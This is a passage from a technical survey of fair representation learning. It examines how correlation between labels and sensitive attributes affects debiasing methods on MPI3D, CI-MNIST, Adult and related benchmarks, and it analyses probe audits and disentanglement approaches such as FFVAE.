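As δ rises, the ceiling on shape accuracy falls linearly, but the improvement in reconstruction from reaching it shrinks much faster. At δ = 0.8, a representation could still predict shape with 60% accuracy while hiding colour, but this would hardly improve reconstruction. Training with shape labels more strongly encourages an encoder to keep the remaining shape information. A method without labels is therefore likely to fall further below the ceiling at high δ, unless its representation keeps some information about colour.

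Hiding colour never conflicts with keeping size and background, so the reward for storing them is the same at every δ. This fits the small decline that Shen and colleagues found. Chance imbalances can't explain much of that decline. In a sample of 7,680 images, the correlation between colour and size would typically be about 0.01, which forces a loss of about half a point at most.

The decline may instead be a side effect of the penalty. When colour and shape are correlated, the two groups' distributions of Z are harder to match, so λ may rise and the penalty may then distort parts of Z that store other properties. In a photograph, size and shape both depend on the object's outline, so an encoder that blurs the outline to hide shape could also lose information about size.

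The slight decline is encouraging for an owner who sells encoded data. It suggests that a correlation between the sensitive attribute and one label need not ruin the data for buyers who want to predict something else. But this finding only applies to attributes that are independent of both colour and shape, as size and background are here.

### Did the test images have the same correlation?

How to read all of the curves depends on whether the test images for each split have the same δ as the training images. MPI3D has no official division into training and test images, so Shen and colleagues had to make their own. They do not say which is the case, and the README for their code does not mention the correlated splits.

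Suppose an encoder hides colour perfectly on training images with δ = 0.6 by altering the copy of Y, as the previous section described. It then misrecords Y for 37.5% of the positive shapes in the first colour, where positive shapes are more common, and for 37.5% of the negative shapes in the second. The table shows what happens when researchers apply this encoder to images with the correlation and to images without it, training and testing the probes on the same kind of image each time.

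| | Images with δ = 0.6 | Images with δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Share recorded as positive, first colour | 50% | 31% |
| Share recorded as positive, second colour | 50% | 69% |
| Balanced accuracy on shape | 70% | 81% |
| Balanced accuracy on colour | 50% | 69% |

Both shape and colour are easier to predict on the uncorrelated images. The encoder cancelled out a difference between the colours that is absent from these images, which created a difference in the opposite direction. If Shen and colleagues probed uncorrelated images, colour accuracy could therefore rise even with a perfect penalty. If they probed images with the same correlation as in training, the rise means that the penalty did not remove all the colour information. The ceilings in the earlier table apply only to the second case.

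Colour can also serve as a shortcut to shape on correlated test images. The representation trained on reconstruction alone predicted colour with 93.5% accuracy. At δ = 0.8, guessing shape from that predicted colour would be about 85% accurate, even if Z held no other information about shape. That is about the same as the 84.6% the debiased representation reached at δ = 0. So if the test images are correlated, some of the fall in shape accuracy may come from losing this shortcut rather than from losing information about the outline. Testing on both correlated and uncorrelated images would separate the two effects.

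### How far the result generalises

Shen and colleagues ran only their own method on the correlated splits, so we can't tell from this experiment whether that method's losses are typical. Another method might lose less accuracy on shape at the same level of colour leakage, or do more damage to size and background.

The experiment also uses a single dataset and a single pair of attributes. Colour and shape belong to the same object and affect the same small part of the photograph. Background colour would probably be easier for an encoder to separate from shape, because it affects different pixels, so an encoder might come closer to the ceiling on splits that correlated shape with background colour instead. It would also be useful to test the reverse, with shape as the sensitive attribute and colour as the label. The theory is the same in both directions, but a real encoder's results may differ.

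### Later versions of the design

Later researchers have correlated MPI3D's properties in other ways, mostly to test disentanglement. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* has nine correlated settings for MPI3D. One ties object colour to shape but also ties horizontal to vertical position, and another ties shape to every other property. None ties colour to shape alone, so none repeats the experiment by Shen and colleagues. *Representation Disentaglement via Regularization by Causal Identification* uses settings with one, two or three correlated pairs, and with one property tied to all the others. It scores methods by DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness), which measures how neatly the separate parts of Z correspond to separate properties, so a high score does not mean that Z hides colour.

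*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) runs a similar test on Shapes3D, a set of rendered objects, by correlating one, two or three pairs of properties. The method's DCI score fell from 0.84 without correlation to about 0.80 in all three cases, but scores varied by 0.02 to 0.11 across three training runs, so the drop is hard to distinguish from noise. The paper gives the correlation as 0.1, which appears to be the width σ in the recipe by Träuble and colleagues. If so, the test was much harder than "0.1 correlation" suggests, because a σ of 0.1 gives a base-rate gap of about 0.83 for properties with many values, each split in the middle.

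The closest parallel comes from research on concept erasure. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses synthetic data with three independent, normally distributed factors and a sensitive concept C. To create C, the researchers add noise to the first factor and cut the result into four equally common classes:

score = ρ · (first factor) + √(1 − ρ²) · noise.

ρ controls how strongly C depends on the first factor. The other two factors are independent of C at every ρ, like size and background in Correlated MPI3D. The score has the same variance at every ρ, so the class sizes don't change. If C had only two classes and the first factor were also split in the middle, the base-rate gap would be (2/π) · arcsin ρ, which is 0.41 at ρ = 0.6 and 0.71 at ρ = 0.9.

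The encoder compresses 16 numbers into four. In plain reconstruction, it benefits from storing the sensitive attribute because the decoder needs it to rebuild the input. That benefit probably explains much of the 93.5% accuracy on colour for reconstruction alone in MPI3D. Giving the decoder C as a separate input removes that benefit.

*MANCE* (2026) compares correlated and unrelated labels on real photographs by erasing each of CelebA's 40 attributes in turn. For each erased attribute, it ranks the other 39 by the size of their correlation with it and measures how well the most and least correlated ones survive. The difference indicates how much a method removes related attributes along with the one it is meant to erase. This covers many more pairs of attributes than Correlated MPI3D. But the correlations are those already in CelebA, so a larger loss on the correlated set need not come from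 the correlation alone.

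## How do different debiasing methods compare as the correlation rises?

Shen and colleagues used their correlated splits to test one method, which does not train on the label it should preserve. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, compared several methods that do. They trained about 3,000 models on Adult and CI-MNIST, the dataset of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds mentioned earlier.

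### The CI-MNIST images

The label Y is 1 for an even digit and 0 for an odd one. The sensitive attribute S is the background colour, blue or red, with random noise added. Each image also has a grey box in its top-left or top-right half. The box covers 16 of the 1,024 pixels and serves as a second attribute that is much harder to notice.

A pair of ratios sets each correlation. A colour ratio of (0.1, 0.9) means that 10% of the even digits and 90% of the odd digits have a blue background. Half of the digits are even, so the base rates of even digits are 10% for blue images and 90% for red ones, and δ is 0.8. A ratio of (0.5, 0.5) gives a δ of 0, and (0.01, 0.99) gives 0.98. The position ratio gives the shares of even and odd digits that have the box on the left. A training set has 50,000 images, so at δ = 0.98 it contains only 250 blue even digits and 250 red odd ones.

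The test set has 10,000 images with no correlation between digit and background colour, however strong the correlation in the training set. The accuracy ceiling of 1 − δ/2 therefore doesn't apply. A model that classified every digit correctly without using the background would have 100% accuracy and no parity gap, so a lower score measures how much the model came to rely on colour.

Reddy and colleagues trained two networks normally, one fully connected and one convolutional (the usual design for images). The other seven models were variants of three debiasing methods. Four used LAFTR, the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues, each with a different objective: statistical parity, equal true-positive rates, equal false-positive rates or equalised odds. Two used CFAIR, which has one adversary per label. The last was FFVAE, which stores information about S in a separate part of Z. Reddy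 and colleagues also tried applying an adversary directly to the predictions, but dropped this method because its training was too unstable.

### Raising the correlation with colour

| Model | Accuracy, δ = 0 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.98 | Parity gap, δ = 0 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fully connected | 95% | 81% | 56% | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary, convolutional | 96% | 88% | 56% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
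| CFAIR | 94% | 82% | 55% | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| FFVAE | 91% | 71% | 51% | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| LAFTR, statistical parity | 96% | 92% | 65% | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| LAFTR, equalised odds | 96% | 92% | 65% | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

Every model got worse as the correlation rose. At δ = 0.98, the ordinary networks, CFAIR and FFVAE did little better than guessing. Only LAFTR was clearly better, with its four variants scoring 64% to 67%.

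Almost all of the lost accuracy comes from reliance on colour. Both colours have a base rate of 50% in the test set, so by Zhao and Gordon's argument, if the parity gap is G, the error rates for the two colours must sum to at least G. Accuracy is then at most 1 − G/2. For the fully connected network at δ = 0.98 this limit is 57%, and the network reached 56%. Every model in the table is within two points of its limit on both correlated sets, which is only possible if nearly all its mistakes follow the colour, with blue even digits classified as odd and red odd digits as even.

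At δ = 0.98, training favours relying on the background colour, because colour alone gives the right answer for about 99% of the training images, whereas the ordinary networks read digits with 95% to 96% accuracy when colour is uninformative. At δ = 0.8, colour alone is right 90% of the time, so the digit is the better clue, and the models lose much less accuracy.

The small number of images in the rare combinations explains little of the drop in accuracy. Reddy and colleagues also made blue backgrounds rare among even and odd digits alike. With a ratio of (0.01, 0.01), the two rare combinations again have 250 images each, but colour does not predict the label. The convolutional network kept its 96% accuracy, compared with 56% at (0.01, 0.99). The fully connected network fell to 84%, and fell to 77% only at (0.001, 0.001), with 25 images in each rare combination.

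*Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) confirms that the correlation does not determine the best achievable trade-off between accuracy and equalised odds, which CFAIR and one LAFTR variant aim for. The training and test images differ only in how common each combination of colour and digit is, so a model that truly had equal error rates for both colours in training would keep them in testing. CFAIR's failure at δ = 0.98 therefore comes from its training, not from a limit imposed by the correlation.

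The statistical parity and equalised odds variants of LAFTR have the same accuracy and the same parity gap to two decimal places. This is surprising with training data this skewed, because parity would require the model to discard nearly everything about the label. Perhaps the adversary had little influence on the encoder, and LAFTR's lead came from some other difference in how it was trained.

### Small attributes and large ones

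The grey box tests the case where the label is correlated with an attribute that nobody is monitoring. Reddy and colleagues set the position ratio to (0.9, 0.1), which gives the box a δ of 0.8 with the label, and left colour uncorrelated. Accuracy fell from 95% to 86% for the fully connected network and from 96% to 90% for the convolutional one. But the parity gap between blue and red images never exceeded 0.04 for any model, so an audit of colour alone would not have detected a problem.

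They then trained again with the box as the sensitive attribute. The next table compares the results with those for colour, both at δ = 0.8, and gives the accuracy of a probe for the sensitive attribute.

| Model (δ = 0.8) | Parity gap, colour | Parity gap, box | Probe accuracy, colour | Probe accuracy, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fully connected | 0.35 | 0.24 | 96% | 67% |
| Ordinary, convolutional | 0.21 | 0.18 | 85% | 88% |
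| CFAIR | 0.35 | 0.01 | 100% | 92% |
| FFVAE | 0.55 | 0.46 | 100% | 100% |
| LAFTR, statistical parity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 100% | 97% |
| LAFTR, equalised odds | 0.15 | 0.13 | 98% | 72% |

Reddy and colleagues conclude that a visually dominant attribute causes more bias than a small one. This clearly holds for the fully connected network and CFAIR. For the convolutional network and LAFTR, the difference is 0.03 or less, which could be noise. Some of the apparent effect in their charts also arises because they raised the colour correlation to 0.98 but the box correlation only to 0.8.

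### The Adult counterpart

Reddy and colleagues varied the correlation on Adult by changing the age cut-offs that define the sensitive groups. When the group of interest is people aged 25 to 43, it makes up half of the high earners and half of everyone else, so δ is 0. When it is people under 30, it makes up 6% of the high earners and 36% of the rest. A quarter of the training set has a high income, so the base rates are about 5% for the under-30s and 33% for everyone else, and δ is 0.28. This correlation is much weaker than those in CI-MNIST, and changing the cut-offs also changes who is in each group, not just the correlation.

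On a balanced test set, the ordinary network's parity gap rose from 0.03 to 0.22 and its accuracy fell from 78% to 71%. LAFTR's gap rose from about 0.04 to 0.17, and its accuracy fell from about 71% to 65%. CFAIR was barely affected, with a gap of 0.02 and an accuracy of 80% among people under 30 and older people. CFAIR therefore ranks above LAFTR on Adult, the reverse of their order on CI-MNIST.

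Weaknesses in the comparison could affect this ranking. CFAIR weights rich and poor people equally in training, which suits a test set with equal numbers of both. The CFAIR variant with an ordinary loss was only 75% accurate. LAFTR's representation for Adult has 8 numbers, compared with 60 for CFAIR. The balanced test set for the under-30s has 908 people, so the parity gap has a sampling error of about 0.03, which retraining with new random seeds does not reduce.

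### What the probes found

The probe results are probably the benchmark's most important finding. On the uncorrelated images, a probe predicted background colour with 91% accuracy from the ordinary fully connected network's representation and 56% from the convolutional one's. Accuracy was 99% or 100% for LAFTR, CFAIR and FFVAE, even though they were trained to hide colour. At δ = 0.98, every probe reached at least 96%.

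These probes cannot have scored well by inferring colour from the digit. They trained on the same correlated images as the encoders, but were scored on the balanced test set, where the label is independent of colour. By the formula from the first section, a probe accuracy of 98% means that the two groups' distributions of Z are at least 0.96 apart. A buyer of the LAFTR representation could build a predictor with a parity gap of at least 0.96, even if LAFTR's own classifier had a gap of 0.15.

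Reddy and colleagues suggest that the methods make decisions fairer by balancing the groups in their loss functions rather than by removing information. Balancing would be enough for an owner who publishes only the classifier's decisions, but not for one who sells the representation.

The paper reports the best value of each measure across a method's settings, but does not make clear whether the best probe score is the highest or the lowest. If it is the highest, the 100% for LAFTR may come from the setting with the weakest fairness penalty. Comparing the methods with the ordinary networks would then be unfair, because the ordinary networks have no such penalty to vary.

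### Why a weak probe makes a representation look fair

A probe can miss information in a representation because the probe is too simple. Suppose that Z consists of two numbers, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The two numbers are always equal in blue images and always different in red images. Neither number on its own is related to colour, so logistic regression, which adds up the numbers with learned weights, learns weights of zero and is 50% accurate. The product of the two numbers gives the colour every time, and a small neural network can learn to compute it. An auditor who used only logistic regression would report that the representation is perfectly fair.

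Adversarial training makes a probe more likely to miss information about S. The encoder learns to defeat one particular adversary, so it may move S into a form that this kind of network misses, and a probe of the same design is then likely to miss it too. In CI-MNIST, the probe and LAFTR's adversary are both small networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. This makes the near-perfect probe scores more convincing, because the probe found the colour despite being no stronger than the adversary. The probe probably succeeded where the adversary failed because it could train on a frozen encoder, while the adversary had to train against one that kept changing.

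It also makes the low scores less convincing. On Adult, probes predicting whether a person was under 30 from LAFTR's representations scored 47% to 55%. Reddy and colleagues take this to mean that age is easy to remove because it is only one of 112 features. A larger probe might have recovered more information about age, since the automated search by Cerrato and colleagues often recovered S from the representations of deterministic methods.

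A probe's score also depends on its training data. When 90% of the training images are red, a probe that always predicts red is right 90% of the time in training and 50% of the time on a balanced test set. The probe for the ordinary convolutional network scored exactly 50% in that setting. This may mean that the network discarded colour, or that the probe learned to make the same prediction every time. Balancing the probe's training set would show which is true.

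### Seeds and model selection

Reddy and colleagues trained each model with three random seeds, averaged the results, and reported the best value of each measure across the method's settings. They chose these values on the test set, which they note favours the models. Choosing them without the test set would make the models look worse, so the conclusion that debiased models remain biased is safe.

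The comparison with ordinary training is less reliable because it depends on how many settings each method could try. LAFTR and CFAIR each had five strengths of fairness penalty to try, and FFVAE had nine combinations of two penalties. Even if the settings made no real difference, the best of five scores would be about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of nine about 1.5. Choosing the best score cannot explain LAFTR's nine-point lead over the ordinary networks at δ = 0.98, but it could explain differences of a point or two.

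Worse, choosing the best value of each measure separately can produce a row of results that no single model achieved. A classifier that always predicts "even" has a parity gap of zero. If the strongest penalty produces such a classifier and the weakest produces an accurate but biased one, the row will combine the parity gap of the first with the accuracy of the second.

One published row is in fact impossible for a single model. When 0.1% of the digits are blue, CFAIR has a reported parity gap of 0.34 and an odds gap of 0.06, where the odds gap is the average of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. On a balanced test set, the rate of positive predictions in each group is the average of its TPR and FPR, so

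parity gap = ½ · |gap in TPR + gap in FPR| ≤ ½ · (|gap in TPR| + |gap in FPR|) = odds gap.

If a model had an odds gap of 0.06, its parity gap, and therefore the best reported parity gap, would be at most 0.06. The most likely explanation is that the odds gap averages the best TPR gap of one model with the best FPR gap of another.

Fairness measures can improve while accuracy falls, so the two should be reported together. When Reddy and colleagues added LAFTR's adversary to FFVAE, the fairness measures improved by 3% to 19% on average, but accuracy fell by 13%. In one of the Adult settings, the merged model has parity and odds gaps of zero, but its accuracy on balanced data is 49%, which is about chance. FFVAE merged with CFAIR does better, but for the under-30s it has the same parity gap as CFAIR alone and is ten points less accurate.

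Choosing models on separate validation data removes the bias towards the test set, but the choice can still be unreliable. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared 13 methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets. They classified each method by whether it helped or harmed each group relative to ordinary training, first on the validation data and then on the test data. The two classifications agreed on three of the seven datasets for LAFTR, and about half of the time over all the methods. On the test data, LAFTR improved results for both groups on three datasets, but helped the better-off group and harmed the other on another three.

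### When only one label counts

CI-MNIST measures how well a representation predicts only the label the encoder was trained on. Pouget and colleagues argue that this kind of test defeats the purpose of fair representation learning. If a user trains a classifier g on any representation Z, replacing Z with the single bit g(Z) leaves the accuracy and the parity gap unchanged, so the test cannot distinguish a rich representation from one that contains only a prediction.

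The one-bit representation even has an advantage, because its owner can check the fairness of all four possible yes/no classifiers on it (always yes, always no, copy the bit, reverse the bit). By this standard, the best representation is a finished prediction, so there is no need for a separate representation. The one-bit code that reached the accuracy ceiling in the section on theory would get a perfect score, although it is useless for every other purpose. Likewise, an encoder for CI-MNIST could discard which digit an image shows and keep only whether it is even, without changing any reported score.

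Pouget and colleagues therefore built TransFair, a benchmark in which the encoder trains on one label and users then predict four others. One of its two datasets covers 183,896 people in California from US census data, with sex as S and an income above $50,000 as the training label. The other contains hospital records, with age as S. The additional labels range from closely related to the training label to almost unrelated. In the census data, they agree with the training label for 55% to 86% of people.

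All five tested methods that learn only from the training label did reasonably well on closely related labels and much worse on weakly related ones. In the hospital data, predicting a weakly related label from a "fair" representation sometimes produced a larger parity gap than predicting it from the raw data. One of the methods, FARE, handled all the labels reasonably well when it trained on each one directly, so the labels are not inherently too hard.

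Adding a reconstruction loss helped FARE on the weakly related labels but hurt it on the closely related ones. It helped two other methods only slightly, and not on every label. Pouget and colleagues note that their users trained only networks with a single hidden layer, so the parity gaps might be larger for users with stronger models.

"Unrelated" means something different in TransFair than in Correlated MPI3D. TransFair's weakly related labels have little to do with the training label but are still correlated with the sensitive attribute S. Pouget and colleagues required this correlation because even a careless user has little opportunity to discriminate when predicting a label independent of S. TransFair therefore tests whether fairness carries over to other labels, whereas Correlated MPI3D tests whether hiding S destroys information that has nothing to do with S. A complete benchmark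 would need both kinds of label.

### Does the 2021 pattern still hold?

CI-MNIST remains usable. *FairIF* (2022) used it in its tests, with CFAIR among the baselines, and the CI-MNIST code now supports more than two background colours and box positions. Newer benchmarks compare more methods on more realistic data, and their results support the finding that debiasing often fails to beat ordinary training. But they mostly test each dataset at a single correlation, so they provide much less evidence about how the methods' losses grow with δ.

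The closest recent parallel is *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025), which includes ColoredMNIST, a similar set of coloured digits, with the correlation set to 0.95. Ordinary training had 98.4% average accuracy but 51.8% accuracy in the worst-off group. The paper compares it with three methods that are not designed to hide S. GroupDRO trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss, JTT gives more weight to examples that a first model got wrong, and DFR retrains only the network's last layer on balanced data. These methods raised the worst group's accuracy to between 69% and 72% and lowered average accuracy by about four points. On Adult, they raised the worst group's accuracy from 71% to between 77% and 79% and lowered average accuracy by about two points.

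DFR was the best of the three on both datasets. Its success suggests that ordinary training had already stored the digit alongside the colour, and that the last layer relied on the colour instead of the digit. This fits the CI-MNIST probes, since a model can make fairer decisions while its representation still contains S. The exact numbers call for caution because the paper's results table lists ResNet-50, an image network, for all methods, yet also covers Adult and a text dataset.

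Tan and colleagues tuned ordinary training as carefully as the debiasing methods, which took more than 10,000 hours of computing on A100 GPUs. With this tuning, most debiasing methods had no significant advantage over ordinary training. On CelebA, with wavy hair as the label and gender as S, ordinary training and LAFTR both had an accuracy of 86.6% and a parity gap of 0.33. MCDP, which penalises the parity gap directly, reduced it to 0.07 but lowered accuracy by six percentage points. RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images and was not designed as a fairness method, gave the most reliable improvement.

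They also found that the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights) and its learning rate affect both accuracy and fairness, and that the best choice differs between datasets. Reddy and colleagues used the same optimiser and learning rate throughout, so some of the differences between the methods they compared may come from that choice.

Tests on artificial correlations may overstate how well debiasing methods work. Tan and colleagues included Waterbirds, in which bird species correlates with a land or water background. DFR increased accuracy there from 85.6% to 89.8% and almost closed the odds gap, but on CelebA it changed accuracy by 0.01 points and left the odds gap unchanged. They conclude that backgrounds may be easier to handle than differences between social groups, and advise against relying on such datasets to evaluate fairness. The warning applies to CI-MNIST too,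 although the methods did badly there even on the easier kind of correlation.

Results for methods that repair a finished classifier are consistent with a loss of accuracy that grows with the initial bias. Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt (2022), in *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods*, repeated each experiment on 20 random divisions of the data. Their fine-tuning method reduced a parity gap of 0.19 on COMPAS to 0.04 and lost one point of balanced accuracy. On Adult, it reduced a gap of 0.32 to 0.01 but lost 16 points. Most of that loss was avoidable, since an older method, which changes decisions close to the threshold in favour of the disadvantaged group, reduced the gap to 0.04 and lost three points. However, the older method needs to know each person's group when it makes the decision.

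*FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) tested 12 mitigation methods, alone and in combination, with seven types of model. Some tests used synthetic patient records, with each dataset given the kind of bias that a particular method is designed to correct. On these, single methods reduced the odds gap by 0.018 on average and combinations reduced it by 0.033. On real records, where the task was to predict strokes, only 22.3% of single-method runs reduced the odds gap, and the gap grew by 0.072 on average. With combinations, it grew by an average of 0.163.

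The gaps in the stroke data cover combinations of race and gender, and some of these groups probably contain very few patients who had a stroke. Before any mitigation, the odds gap was exactly 0.500 for one model and 1.000 for another, and such round numbers could arise by chance when a group has only a few patients. The average increases may therefore exaggerate the harm, but they give no reason to expect that a method chosen without testing will help.

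Another method removes the correlation from the data before training. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2025) does this by recording some people with positive labels in the favoured group as members of the other group, until φ is zero. In the earlier split of 8,000 images with δ = 0.6, the favoured group has 3,200 positives and 800 negatives, and the other group has the reverse. Reassigning 2,400 of the 3,200 positives leaves a base rate of 50% in both recorded groups.

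In ten prediction tasks with tabular data and six types of model, the full method reduced three fairness gaps by about half on average and slightly outperformed five existing methods. The gain comes from falsifying the group column for 30% of the records in this example, so the method works only to the extent that the model relies on that column. In CI-MNIST, a red background would stay red whatever value the column held. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that other columns can stand in for the group, and they search for a nonzero value of φ that compensates for this.

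## Does separating the sensitive part of a representation preserve the rest?

LAFTR and CFAIR try to remove S from the whole of Z. A disentanglement method instead gathers the information about S in one part of Z, so that deleting that part ideally leaves all other information intact. FFVAE (Flexibly Fair VAE), by Creager and colleagues, is the best-known method of this kind. It was among the weakest methods on CI-MNIST, but it did very well in its original test on DSpritesUnfair.

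### How FFVAE works

FFVAE is a variational autoencoder whose encoder splits Z in two. Z_S contains one number for each sensitive attribute, and Z_rest contains everything else. Training maximises the average, over all records, of

log p(X | Z_rest, Z_S) + α · log p(S | Z_S) − γ · D_parts − D_prior.

The first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds the record X. The decoder receives both parts, so the encoder doesn't have to copy S into Z_rest to get a good reconstruction.

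The second term measures how well Z_S predicts S. FFVAE converts each number in Z_S directly into a probability for its attribute, without a separate classifier, so a large α pushes information about each attribute into its own number.

D_parts measures how far the parts of the representation, Z_rest and each number in Z_S, are from being independent. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the parts' joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent. To estimate it, FFVAE shuffles each part separately across a batch of encoded records, which breaks any link between the parts. A discriminator network learns to tell real combinations from shuffled ones, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. The numbers within Z_rest may still be correlated.

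D_prior is the standard variational autoencoder penalty from the first section.

After training, the owner deletes the number for S or replaces it with random noise. With several sensitive attributes, the owner can delete the numbers for any combination of them, so the same encoder can serve one user who needs parity by gender and another who needs it by gender and age together.

The prediction term and the independence penalty depend on each other. If Z_S determines S and Z_rest is independent of Z_S, then Z_rest is also independent of S, and every predictor built on it satisfies statistical parity. If α is too small, Z_S may record S poorly, and Z_rest can then contain the missing information about S without increasing D_parts.

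### The DSpritesUnfair result

Creager and colleagues trained FFVAE with shape and size as the sensitive attributes. They then trained classifiers to predict whether the object is on the right, a label the encoder had not used. They compared FFVAE with three other models: β-VAE and FactorVAE, which encourage the parts of the representation to be independent without using the sensitive attributes, and a version of FFVAE without the independence penalty. For β-VAE and FactorVAE, they deleted the number in the representation most correlated with the sensitive attribute.

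With size as the sensitive attribute, which is unrelated to position, every method had high accuracy and a small parity gap. With shape as the sensitive attribute, FFVAE almost eliminated the gap and lost very little accuracy, while no baseline reduced it by more than about 0.05.

This looks like an escape from the accuracy floor, but the floor is very low here. By the earlier calculation from the printed sampling formula, squares make up only 13.8% of the images, and 92.5% of them lie on the right, compared with 61.4% of the other shapes (δ = 0.31). The cheapest way to equalise the two rates is to leave the large group alone and lower the squares' rate to 61.4%. This misclassifies 31.0% of the squares, and the overall error is

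0.138 × 0.310 = 0.043.

Exact parity therefore lowers a perfect classifier's accuracy by only 4.3 points. With two groups of equal size and the same δ, the loss would be 15.5 points. The theory allows a small loss for groups this uneven, so the result doesn't show that separating the parts avoids the trade-off. The overall accuracy also hides that the errors fall on the squares, nearly a third of which are misclassified.

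The baselines could have reduced the gap much further, since the floor for a reduction of 0.05 is a loss of only 0.7 points.

Results on real data were less clear. On Communities & Crime, a table of statistics on 1,994 US neighbourhoods, FFVAE was generally more accurate than its rivals, but not for every combination of sensitive attributes. On CelebA, with heavy make-up as the label, neither FFVAE nor β-VAE was better throughout, and FFVAE did not reach a small gap for some groups. Creager and colleagues also found that classifiers were more accurate but much less fair when trained on the encoder's average output instead of a random draw, so some of the apparent fairness on CelebA came from noise in the encoding.

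### Independent parts are not the same as separate properties

Suppose an encoder stored an object's true position in one part of its representation and its shape in another. Deleting the shape would leave the position intact, and a classifier for position would have a parity gap of 0.31, the same as the labels. Separating the properties perfectly therefore does not reduce the parity gap. FFVAE reduced it because its penalty requires the parts to be independent, whereas true position and true shape are correlated.

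An encoder could satisfy the penalty by storing each object's left-to-right position as a percentile within its group, with squares in one group and all other shapes in the other. The percentiles have the same distribution in both groups, so they are independent of S. A decoder that receives both the percentile and the group can still recover the true column, so the reconstruction loses nothing. But a square in column 24 has about the same percentile as another shape in column 15, so the percentile alone does not identify the column.

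After the owner deletes Z_S, a user does best by predicting "right" for every percentile above 38.6. This rule is correct for every shape except squares, where it misplaces those in columns 17 to 24 and some in column 25. The misplaced squares make up 31% of all squares, so the error is exactly the 4.3% floor. The remaining part is fair because it no longer records position itself.

This code is a constructed example, and FFVAE may have learned something else. But one audit by Creager and colleagues suggests that Z_rest had changed. They trained one classifier to predict shape from Z_rest and another to predict it from the true values of the other properties. At high α, the classifier trained on Z_rest did worse. If Z_rest had stored the true position, it would have contained at least as much information about shape as position does, so either Z_rest had lost some information about position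 or the classifier failed to use it.

Träuble and colleagues prove a general version of the conflict for autoencoders that assume independent parts. Under certain smoothness conditions, such a model can match the training distribution exactly only if its parts mix the correlated properties. If each part represented a single property, the model would generate every combination of properties, including those that are rare in the training data, so it could not reproduce the distribution. Training the model to fit the data better therefore pushes it away from disentanglement.

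They also tested this on 4,260 models. In the experiments without labels, they used six types of autoencoder and scored how hard it was to separate a pair of properties in the representation. A higher score means more mixing. The table compares the scores for the pair they correlated with those for the typical uncorrelated pair. A smaller σ means a stronger correlation.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Typical uncorrelated pair |
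|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites, orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D, the arm's two axes | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and small on the other two datasets. In the best-separated of the 180 models trained on the most correlated Shapes3D data, two numbers in the representation each stored a mixture of size and angle. One varied along the line on which size and angle rise together, and the other varied across it. The models also became less fair as the correlation rose.

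Träuble and colleagues found two remedies. They corrected the mixed numbers after training using labels for only 100 images, which reduced the Shapes3D score at σ = 0.2 from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differ in a single property often separated the properties perfectly, even under strong correlation. But they note that such pairs may be impossible to obtain for people, since nobody can photograph the same person with a different sex or race. An encoder that recovers the true properties also brings back the parity gap wherever the correlation still holds.

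### Unfairness without any correlation

In *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) proved that even when labels are independent of the sensitive attribute, a classifier with the correct label probabilities for every input can violate statistical parity.

For example, let S and Y be two independent fair coin flips, and let the record X be 1 if either of them is 1. When X is 0, Y must be 0. When X is 1, Y is 1 with probability 2/3, so the most accurate classifier predicts Y = 1. It makes this prediction for everyone with S = 1 but only half of those with S = 0, so the parity gap is 0.5 even though δ is 0. S and Y cannot always be recovered from X. Locatello and colleagues accept that in cases like this, there may be no representation that allows predictions that are both good and fair.

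They then examined 12,600 autoencoders, trained without labels on seven image datasets in which every property is independent of the others. They used each pair of properties in turn as label and sensitive attribute, and measured the total variation distance between the predictions for one group and the overall predictions. On five of the datasets, the average distance reached 15–25% for some representations. More disentangled representations tended to be fairer on all seven datasets, by every measure of disentanglement but one.

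More accurate representations also tended to be fairer, as expected from Zhao and Gordon's argument. When δ is 0, the parity gap can't exceed the sum of the two groups' error rates, so a classifier that predicts Y perfectly has no gap. Disentanglement probably helps partly by making Y easier to predict. This benefit disappears when the distribution of Y differs between the groups, because an accurate classifier then reproduces the difference.

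### Labels do not resolve the conflict

FFVAE trains on labels for S, and an owner could add labels for Y as well. But Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) proved in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* that if two attributes are correlated and the encoder stores them in two independent parts, at least one part must lose information about its attribute, even with labels for both. Otherwise each part would determine its attribute, and the attributes would be independent too.

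In a calculated example with two noisy measurements of two properties whose correlation was 0.8, ordinary regression explained 91.9% of the variance in the properties. When the parts of the representation were independent, this fell to 69.8%.

Funke and colleagues therefore require the parts of a representation to be independent only among records with the same value of an attribute. In the simple case, this conditional method explained 90.9% of the variance, and the figure was the same on data without the correlation, where ordinary regression fell to 87.6%. They also trained classifiers on CelebA images resampled so that most men smiled and most women did not. The ordinary classifier misclassified 49% of the rare non-smiling men, while the conditional method misclassified 25%.

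An accurate classifier will still have a parity gap of about δ wherever the correlation holds, just as with the condition Z ⊥ S | Y in the section on theory.

### A third part for shared information

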